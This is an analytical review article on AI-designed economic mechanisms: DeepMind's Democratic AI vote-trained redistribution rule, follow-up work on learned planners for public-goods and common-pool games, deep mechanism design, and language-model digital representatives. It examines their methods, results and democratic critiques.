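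$$S = J + \bot(J)\sum_i \sum_{t=2}^{10} \log p\big(\bot(c_i^t)\big)$$

$J$ is the expected number of votes, $p(c_i^t)$ is the probability that player $i$ makes the contribution it made in round $t$, and $\bot$ marks a quantity that the method treats as fixed. The second term makes contributions more likely if they occurred in games that won many votes. It starts at round 2 because in round 1 players have not yet experienced the rule.

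After training, the team tested the rule on new people, added the new data to the old and repeated the process.

### How much the voting formula decides

The network was trained on this formula rather than on direct human votes, and the formula favours some rules over others. One extra coin raises the relative payout of a tail player with 2 coins by 0.5, but that of the head player by only 0.1, so it does five times as much to win a tail player's vote, and there are three tail players. Training to maximise such votes therefore strongly pushes the network to favour the poorer players, as long as the head player keeps contributing. The tournament used the same formula, so the liberal egalitarian rule's win there is not independent evidence that people prefer it.

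The formula also ignores the coins that players keep. In the example above, a head player that contributes 5 coins instead of none under the liberal egalitarian rule ends up 2.5 coins poorer, but its payout rises from zero to 2.5, so the formula makes the player more likely to vote for the rule. The network can win votes by getting people to contribute, even when contributing makes them worse off. This may partly explain why the rule it learned is so hard on people who contribute little.

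The formula was based on how people voted. In the preprint's regressions, relative payout was the only measure that predicted votes in all four later contests between algorithmic rules, but payout in plain coins was more strongly associated with votes in two of them, against the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules. The formula is a simplification, and the final human votes matter because the new players could vote for any reason, so their votes could have shown it to be wrong.

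### The learned rule and the contests

Like the liberal egalitarian rule, the learned rule pays players broadly in proportion to the fraction of their endowment they contribute. However, it returns almost nothing to a player who contributes less than about half of their endowment, and gives what it withholds to the other players. It balanced total income and equality well compared with rival rules.

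In each contest, groups of four people played for real money. They first played ten rounds with equal sharing, then ten rounds under each of two rules, presented as "referee A" and "referee B", and voted for the one they wanted for a final four rounds. Each rule's chance of being used in those rounds equalled its share of the group's four votes, so nobody could gain by voting for the rule they liked less. Koster and colleagues call this a majoritarian election, though strictly it is a lottery weighted by votes. In training, the network likewise maximised the number of votes rather than the chance of a majority.

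The table gives the learned rule's share of the vote. The rows by endowment come from the preprint.

| Coins per tail player | Against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian | Against the rule trained on rational players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.8% | 62.2% | 43.5% | 55.4% |
| 4 | 70.3% | 66.7% | 51.8% | 51.4% |
| 6 | 62.8% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 66.7% |
| 8 | 68.8% | 57.5% | 51.1% | 64.5% |
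| 10 | 70.7% | 59.8% | 64.5% | 48.0% |
| Overall, as published | 66.2% of 776 | 60.8% of 740 | 54.5% of 1,744 | 57.2% of 736 |

The learned rule clearly beat the strict egalitarian and libertarian rules at every level of inequality, but its win over the liberal egalitarian rule is much less secure. It did best against that rule, with 64.5% of the votes, when all players had 10 coins. In those games the liberal egalitarian and libertarian rules are identical, because contributing a larger fraction is the same as contributing more coins. In the games with unequal endowments, the learned rule won 711 of 1,396 votes, or 50.9%, which is practically a tie.

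At the greatest inequality, most people voted against the trained rule. Koster and colleagues combined those games with the next most unequal ones, where the rule's combined vote share was 47.4%, and reported no reliable difference. For moderate inequality, with 6 or 8 coins per tail player, they reported a reliable lead, with 54.5% of the vote. The overall figure is slightly inconsistent with the preprint's breakdown, in which the votes add up to 1,768, not 1,744, which would make the overall result 53.8%.

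The formula did not predict this pattern. When virtual players chose between the same two rules, the learned rule received between 51% and 52% of the votes at every level of inequality, whereas its share among people ranged from 43.5% to 64.5%.

The last column of the table shows whether human data were necessary. The team trained a second network in the same way, but replaced the virtual players with "rational" ones that adjust their contributions to earn as much as possible. When endowments were unequal, this network learned to pay mainly the tail players. With real people, the head player soon stopped contributing, and everyone lost, including the tail players. When endowments were equal, the two learned rules were about equally popular. Because the rational players voted by the same formula as the virtual ones, the contest shows only the value of imitating how people contribute, not what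 the network gained from data on how they vote.

In a final contest, the learned rule competed with human referees. The team trained 61 former players as referees for up to an hour. The trainees practised redistributing money among virtual players and were shown how many votes they had won. In the contest, they earned £2 for every vote from real players. The team delayed the rule's decisions so that it would not win merely by being faster. Of the 244 new players recruited for these games, 219 voted, and the published result is 62.4% for the learned rule.

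The human referees tied payouts less closely to contributions than the learned rule did. In particular, they gave tail players too little for contributing generously out of small endowments. But the contest covered only games with 4 coins per tail player, where the learned rule had barely beaten the liberal egalitarian one. A referee who calculated payouts with the liberal egalitarian formula might have done about as well as the network.

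### Majorities, minorities and crowdworkers

In DeepMind's summary for general readers, Koster and colleagues suggested that learning from votes may make AI systems less likely to adopt unsafe or unfair policies. However, a system that maximises votes can sacrifice a minority, a problem known as the "tyranny of the majority". The team acknowledged this danger but considered it less acute in their game because the rich player was the minority, as the rich are in most societies.

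This reply depends on using a rich player as the example. The failure of the rule trained on rational players shows that the head player's wealth protected it. At the greatest inequality, the head player held 10 of the group's 16 coins and could hurt everyone by withholding them. A poor minority would have no such power. Koster and colleagues suggest adding protections for minorities to the network's objective, much as laws protect them in democracies. Somebody would then have to decide which groups to protect and how strongly, which is the kind of choice the method was supposed to keep researchers from making.

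Voting has other difficulties when there are more than two options. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies impossibility results from voting theory to AI systems trained on human feedback. In one well-known problem, majorities may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which leaves no clear winner. The Democratic AI team found no such cycle in its tournament of virtual players, but the tournament covered only one family of rules and one kind of voter.

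Who votes also matters. The participants were users of two crowdwork platforms, Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, in Britain and the United States. The team recorded no personal information about them, so nobody can check whether they were more representative than the researchers whose bias the method was meant to avoid. As a possible remedy, *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) proposes replacing ad hoc groups of raters with panels drawn by lot to match the population. Even these panels would not guarantee a fair range of opinion, since people with the same demographics can have different values.

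### Voting for a rule nobody has explained

The players learned about each rule only by playing under it. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that people might have voted differently after reading a description, as they sometimes do in experiments on risky choices. But they note that some AI-designed rules may be impossible to put into words, and that the results could depend on the wording. The first concern hardly applies to this rule, because they left out memory to keep it simple enough to describe. A fair test would be to tell people that they will get almost nothing back if they contribute less than half, and see whether they still want the rule.

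The team also cites a survey in which players judged the learned rule more transparent and predictable than the strict egalitarian one. That is odd, since no rule is easier to predict than an equal split. Players who called a rule more transparent were also more likely to vote for it, so the answers may largely reflect which rule they liked.

### Is it democratic?

Koster and colleagues reject "AI government", in which machines would make public policy without human intervention. They describe Democratic AI as a research method for finding promising rules, and want elected representatives to decide whether to use them. People would also choose the rival rules and examine the result. Keeping these decisions with people answers the worry about handing power to a machine, but leaves open whether the method should be called "democratic".

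Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, describe the Democratic AI work as experimental economics combined with machine learning, and object that democracy is more than majority voting. They draw on several traditions in political philosophy. Joseph Schumpeter thought democracy depended on competition between leaders who then govern, and Robert Dahl thought it depended on organised groups that press their interests. Jürgen Habermas emphasised deliberation, in which people may change their minds when they hear better arguments. Chantal Mouffe considers conflict a legitimate part of politics that need not end in agreement.

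The point about deliberation fits the experiment best. The players could not discuss the rules, and in the voting formula a person's vote depends only on payouts, so no argument could change it. Sætra and colleagues also fear that using the word loosely makes it easier to replace citizens' political involvement with technical optimisation, controlled by the companies that own the data and computers. A later article in Communications of the ACM repeated the charge that "Democratic AI" dilutes the concept of democracy.

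*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) criticises much alignment research for ignoring lasting disagreements about values and presents the 2022 experiment as an example of work that takes them into account.

In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, which is about alignment in general, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) distinguish the technical problem of making a system follow certain norms from the problem of deciding what the norms should be. Koster and colleagues made progress on the technical problem, since their network turned a measure of approval into a rule that people often voted for. On the second problem, they let players choose between two finished rules, but they themselves decided who would vote, how to count the votes and what the alternatives would be.

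According to Steingrüber and Baum, the democratic answer to moral uncertainty is to give everyone affected a say. This is easy in a four-player game, where everyone affected takes part, but a tax also affects people who have no say in it, such as children and future taxpayers. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues later conceded in their review *Deep mechanism design* (2025) that training on votes offers "only a limited version of democracy", without deliberation, institutions or representative leadership.

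## Learned institutions and language agents, 2022–2026

The Democratic AI team trained its vote-winning rule by first imitating people and then designing a rule for them. This order causes two problems, which Tacchetti and his colleagues worked on in 2022. People change how they play as they discover what a rule rewards, so a designer who keeps adjusting the rule is always fitting it to their past behavior. Also, learning how people behave under a good rule requires records of them playing under it, which nobody can collect before the rule exists.

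### Rules for players who are still learning

Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *The Good Shepherd*, dealt with changing behaviour by training in two nested loops. Tacchetti is the last of the four authors. In the inner loop, the rule (the "mechanism") stays fixed while simulated participants play under it again and again, each time changing their own behaviour slightly to earn more. In the outer loop, the method adjusts the mechanism and starts again with new, untrained participants. In symbols, the participants learn by

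$$\theta_p^{t+1} = \theta_p^t + \gamma_p\,\nabla_{\theta_p} R_p(\theta_m, \theta_p^t)$$

and the outer loop adjusts the mechanism's parameters $\theta_m$ to increase

$$\bar{R}_m(\theta_m) = \sum_t R_m(\theta_m, \theta_p^t)$$

Here $\theta_p^t$ are a participant's parameters at step $t$, $\gamma_p$ is the size of its learning steps, and $R_p$ and $R_m$ are the returns of the participant and the mechanism. The sum covers the whole learning period, so a mechanism scores well only if participants quickly learn what it rewards.

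To improve the mechanism, the designer has to know how a change to it would affect everything the participants go on to learn. If the designer can see how they learn, he or she can use calculus to trace the effect through every step. For other cases, the team built a second version that runs the inner loop 256 times with randomly altered mechanisms and moves towards the ones that did best.

The team first tried the method on twelve simple two-player games, where the "mechanism" was one of the players. It matched the best alternative strategy in eleven games and beat all the alternatives in the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting although both would be better off if they cooperated. The mechanism was maximising its own return in these games, and the team reported only that return. The results therefore show that one player can steer another who is learning, but not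 whether the other player benefits.

In the investment game from Democratic AI, the mechanism was meant to maximize the players' total income, and it outperformed equal sharing, random sharing and both proportional rules. Contributing everything is already the best strategy under the libertarian rule, so the mechanism probably beat that rule by rewarding contributions more, which gets players to contribute sooner. Under the libertarian rule, each contributed coin earns a net 0.6 coins. At the simulation's learning rate, ten steps raise the fraction contributed by 0.6 for a player with an endowment of 1, but by only 0.18 for a player with an endowment of 0.3.

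The trained mechanism also did best in a test with 236 groups of four people. When somebody dropped out, the software made random moves in their place. These moves made up 39% of all responses. Balaguer and colleagues removed them from the analysis, but the remaining players had already reacted to them.

### Starting from a random rule

The other problem was the lack of records from good rules. Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *HCMD-zero*, a seven-author paper with Tacchetti again last, started from a random rule and improved it together with the model of the players. Each cycle has four steps:

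1. Groups of four people play the investment game twice under the current rule and vote for the game they preferred. The rule is the same both times, so any preference comes from how the players happened to behave.
2. Neural networks learn to imitate the contributions and votes in all the data so far.
3. The rule trains against a copy of itself for the votes of these virtual players.
4. All the rules so far compete in simulation. If the newest one no longer has a meaningful advantage, the process stops.

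This removes the need for a rival rule to train against and a hand-written voting formula, both of which the researchers had chosen in Democratic AI. Unlike that formula, the new model of votes can account for the coins that players keep, because it receives everyone's endowments, contributions and payouts. It is still a simple weighted sum, so it cannot represent a voter who minds being behind others but not being ahead of them.

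The process stopped after seven cycles, with 1,656 participants and a cost of about $40,000. People's behaviour changed along with the rule. The model from the second cycle predicted the fourth batch of games about 23% worse than a model trained on that batch, and the model from the third cycle about 14% worse.

The final rule resembled the one from Democratic AI but took only about a quarter as many games to develop. Both gave almost nothing to players who contributed little. When the poorer players had 8 coins each and put in 2, a head player who contributed nothing got about 17% of the fund under the rule from the fourth cycle and 6.1% under the final one.

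In a test with new players, the rule won 54.3% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, almost the same as the 54.5% in the 2022 study. The result narrowly misses statistical significance (p < 0.06). Starting from nothing therefore works about as well as starting from a strong rival, but neither has produced a convincing win over the liberal egalitarian rule. People also have to live under the unfinished rules, which is harmless in a game with small stakes but not with real taxes. Balaguer and colleagues suggest excluding harmful rules in advance or simulating the first cycles.

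### Sharing a resource that can run out

In the investment game, players receive new money every round. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), with Tacchetti as third of ten authors, studied a game in which the group can deplete the shared resource it depends on, in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource*. They trained a planner to maximise players' earnings rather than their votes.

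The game starts with a pool of 200 "flowers". In each round, the planner gives player $i$ a number of flowers $e_i$. The player returns $c_i$ of them and keeps the rest as earnings. Returned flowers grow by 40%, but the pool $R$ can never hold more than 200:

$$R_t = \min\Big(200,\; R_{t-1} - \sum_i e_i + 1.4\sum_i c_i\Big)$$

If the planner hands out all 200 flowers, the players must return about 143 of them, or 71%, to refill the pool. Each player would do better by keeping more and letting the others refill it. If the pool empties, the game ends for everyone.

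The team compared the planner with three rules that mix equal and proportional sharing:

$$e_{i,t} = w\,\frac{R_t}{4} + (1-w)\,R_t\,\frac{c_{i,t-1}}{\sum_j c_{j,t-1}}$$

With $w = 1$, everyone receives the same number of flowers, so players can free ride. With $w = 0$, players receive flowers in proportion to what they returned in the last round. A player who returns nothing in one round therefore receives nothing in the next, has nothing to return, and is permanently excluded.

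As in Democratic AI, the team trained a graph network on virtual players, but this time the network had a memory. The virtual players imitated people from 537 games. In the first experiment, 40 groups of four people played 40 rounds under each rule. The table also gives the Gini coefficient of the players' earnings, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone earns the same.

| Rule | Games in which the pool lasted | All four players still active at the end | Gini coefficient |
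|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | all of these | about 0.1 |
| Mixed ($w = 0.5$) | 30% | all of these | about 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | none of these | just under 0.4 |
| Trained planner | 65% | 55% of these | just over 0.2 |

Players earned about 150% more in total under the trained planner than under the proportional rule, which was the best of the other three. The low inequality under the equal and mixed rules doesn't count in their favor, since most of those groups soon had nothing left to share. The planner's advantage over the proportional rule was that it kept more people in the game, though it didn't make the pool last significantly longer.

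It did so by being strict when the pool was low and sharing more equally when it was full. It also forgave players who returned too little, typically giving them nothing for one to five rounds and then making a generous offer. Forgiveness makes sense here because an excluded player cannot help refill the pool. The Diplomacy agents, by contrast, punished a broken contract until the end of the game.

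Koster and colleagues then wrote their own rule to copy this pattern, using the formula above with $w = (R/200)^{22}$. The rule shares about 10% of the flowers equally when the pool holds 180 and 57% when it holds 195, and divides the rest in proportion to past returns. In a second experiment, this rule produced as much income as the trained planner, with less inequality. Simulations with the virtual players had predicted its success, although the players' training data contained no games played under it.

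The team next retrained the planner on 990 games and tested it against the handwritten rule, using 80 groups for each. The new planner produced more income but more inequality, and players clearly preferred the handwritten rule. They found it fairer and easier to understand, and were more willing to play under it again. However, they had read how the handwritten rule worked, but were told only that the planner aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. It is hard to say how much of their preference came from this difference in explanation rather than from the rule itself.

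A final experiment tested whether the planner would still succeed as players gained experience. Groups played three games in a row, each lasting at least 25 rounds and ending unpredictably. Income rose from the first game to the third under the planner but fell under the proportional rule, even though players under that rule had read that they could sustain the pool if everyone kept 29%.

The participants all came from Britain and the United States, and the team recorded no demographic data. The planner in the game controls all access to the resource, whereas people in a real fishery take fish themselves. The results therefore apply more directly to an authority that sets quotas or hands out grants.

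### Choosing who deals with whom

A planner can also influence cooperation without controlling any money. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and five colleagues (2023) trained one to recommend which members of a group should be connected. Sixteen people play 15 rounds on a network. In each round, a player either cooperates, which costs 0.05 per neighbour and gives each neighbour 0.1, or defects at no cost. The planner, a graph network trained on simulated players, then suggests links to add or remove, which the players involved can refuse.

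About 70% of players cooperated at the start. In networks that never changed, cooperation fell to 42.8% by the last round. With a handwritten strategy that separates defectors from cooperators, taken from earlier research, it ended at 61.2%, and with the trained planner it rose to 77.7%.

The planner separated defectors from each other and moved them into small neighbourhoods made up almost entirely of cooperators, rather than isolating them. Defectors still earned at least as much as cooperators on average, so money alone cannot explain why people cooperated more. McKee and colleagues suggest that a sense of fairness or a wish to conform may explain it, but they did not test either.

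They tested whether the strategy they had identified was what made the planner work. They wrote a simple planner that looks only at the round number and at whether each pair of players cooperated. For example, it recommends breaking a link between a cooperator and a defector with 4.8% probability in the first round and 72.2% in the last. It did as well as the neural network. Cooperation declined under two other planners that created similarly dense or denser networks of players but ignored who cooperated. As in the flower game, people could replace the neural network with a short rule once they had learned from it what to look for. This largely answers the objection that nobody can understand a learned rule, at least for games this simple.

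### What learning can add to economics

Of the papers with Tacchetti as first author, the 2025 review *Deep mechanism design* makes the fullest case for this research. It begins with the limits of the usual methods in economics. Economists can prove which auction earns the most for a seller with one item, but have only partly solved the problem for two items and two bidders. When they simulate more complicated markets, they usually have to decide by hand what kinds of rules to try. A neural network can search a much larger range of rules and work with simulated people who are not perfectly rational.

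Auctions provide the clearest evidence. RegretNet, a pair of networks that decide who gets which item and what they pay, rediscovered the best known designs in cases economists had solved and raised more revenue than earlier designs in cases they hadn't. Other networks return money to bidders, which is useful when a government wants a licence to go to whoever values it most and isn't trying to make a profit. But if a bidder's refund depends on their own bid, they have a reason to bid dishonestly. ML Anthology lists Tacchetti as first author of a 2022 workshop paper on learning truthful and efficient auction rules.

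Learned tax rules are harder to evaluate. The review discusses the AI Economist, a system that learned to tax simulated workers who gather materials and build houses. It set marginal rates above 50% at every income level and up to 80% for people on lower incomes, which few governments would consider. Tacchetti and colleagues take this as a warning that a learned policy is only as good as the simulated people it was trained on.

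### Where the models of people fail

The review criticizes both main ways of building simulated people. One is imitation, which predicts that people will behave much as they did in the data, so it can miss a jump from one equilibrium to another, as when telephones suddenly spread because enough people had one. In the stag hunt, a model trained on hunters who always pick apples would still predict that they pick apples, even under a rule that would get them to hunt the stag together.

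The alternative is to infer what people want and assume that they pursue it. But people who have settled into an equilibrium rarely reveal what they would do outside it. If two hunters always go for the stag, one can infer that they prefer it to the apples on offer, but not how many apples would make them switch. Collecting data under many rules, as HCMD-zero does, helps with both problems, but only for rules similar to those people have tried.

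Participants may also manipulate the mechanism. They could look for behaviour that exploits a finished rule, much as attackers look for images that fool a vision system. If they know that their behaviour will train the next rule, they could also act to influence it. In HCMD-zero, rich players could withhold their coins until the system learned that they contribute only when it favours them. Tacchetti and colleagues write that this second kind of manipulation has no direct parallel in computer vision or language models. That seems too strong, since people who rate a chatbot's answers can also slant their ratings to influence its training. Neither the learned rules nor the training methods are guaranteed to prevent manipulation.

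In the review, Tacchetti and colleagues are equally cautious about using these systems. Public policies need to be transparent to be legitimate, but more powerful networks are usually harder to explain. They call the field largely a proof of concept and consider its mechanisms unready for the real world, especially for redistributing wealth or managing public health. They hope language models will supply some of the deliberation that Democratic AI lacked, by helping people reach agreement through discussion as well as voting.

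### Language models as representatives

Simulated people would be useful for testing a procedure for discussion, as they were for the investment game, but they would have to write text rather than only choose a number of coins. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write what a particular person would have written. Tacchetti is the last of nine authors, and the group first presented the work at a workshop in 2023.

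Their test case is a procedure for finding consensus. Three to five people in Britain each write an opinion on a question such as whether to adopt a universal basic income. A language model acting as mediator drafts a statement for the group, each person critiques it, and the mediator revises the draft. The digital representative writes the critique in a person's place, using the question, the person's opinion and the draft.

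Jarrett and colleagues argue that a good representative need not copy a person's exact words, because style may make no difference to the result. Nor is it enough for its words to be close to the person's, since small differences can grow over several rounds of interaction. They therefore judge representatives by the outcome. If $\pi^*$ is how the real people behave and $\tilde{\pi}$ is how the group behaves with representatives in it, the measure is

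$$\max_{\tau,\,Q}\; \mathcal{L}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim f(\pi^*,\tau)}\,Q(\omega),\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim f(\tilde{\pi},\tau)}\,Q(\omega)\Big)$$

Here $\tau$ is the decision procedure, $f$ gives the outcomes $\omega$ that $\tau$ leads to, $Q$ measures how much each participant likes an outcome, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the size of the gap between the two results. A perfect representative has a gap of zero for every procedure and every measure under consideration.

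The team trained two models on critiques from 1,828 people and tested them on 462 others. The models had 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, both small by today's standards. One person in the test group supported a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive the rich abroad. The larger model agreed with the draft and added the same worry, while the smaller one only praised the draft for capturing the nuances of the issue.

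When trained representatives replaced one participant or the whole group, the revised statements scored about as well with participants as those based on real critiques. Untrained models made the statements clearly worse. Replacing the whole group is the more informative test, because the mediator tended to ignore a single unusual critique, so one poor representative did little damage.

The experiment covers much less than the definition. It used one procedure and one measure of approval, a language model's estimate of how much each person would agree. No participant said whether their representative spoke for them. The representatives also worked from each person's own opinion, which is much easier than representing someone who has said nothing. Jarrett and colleagues intend the representatives for trying out procedures in simulation before a final test with real people, and do not propose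 that they replace anyone in an actual decision.

Several of Tacchetti's colleagues have also applied game theory to the output of language models. Gemp, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*, treated negotiations as games in which a solver picks a model's next move, such as an assertive tone or a day to propose for a meeting. They found that models earned higher rewards with this guidance.
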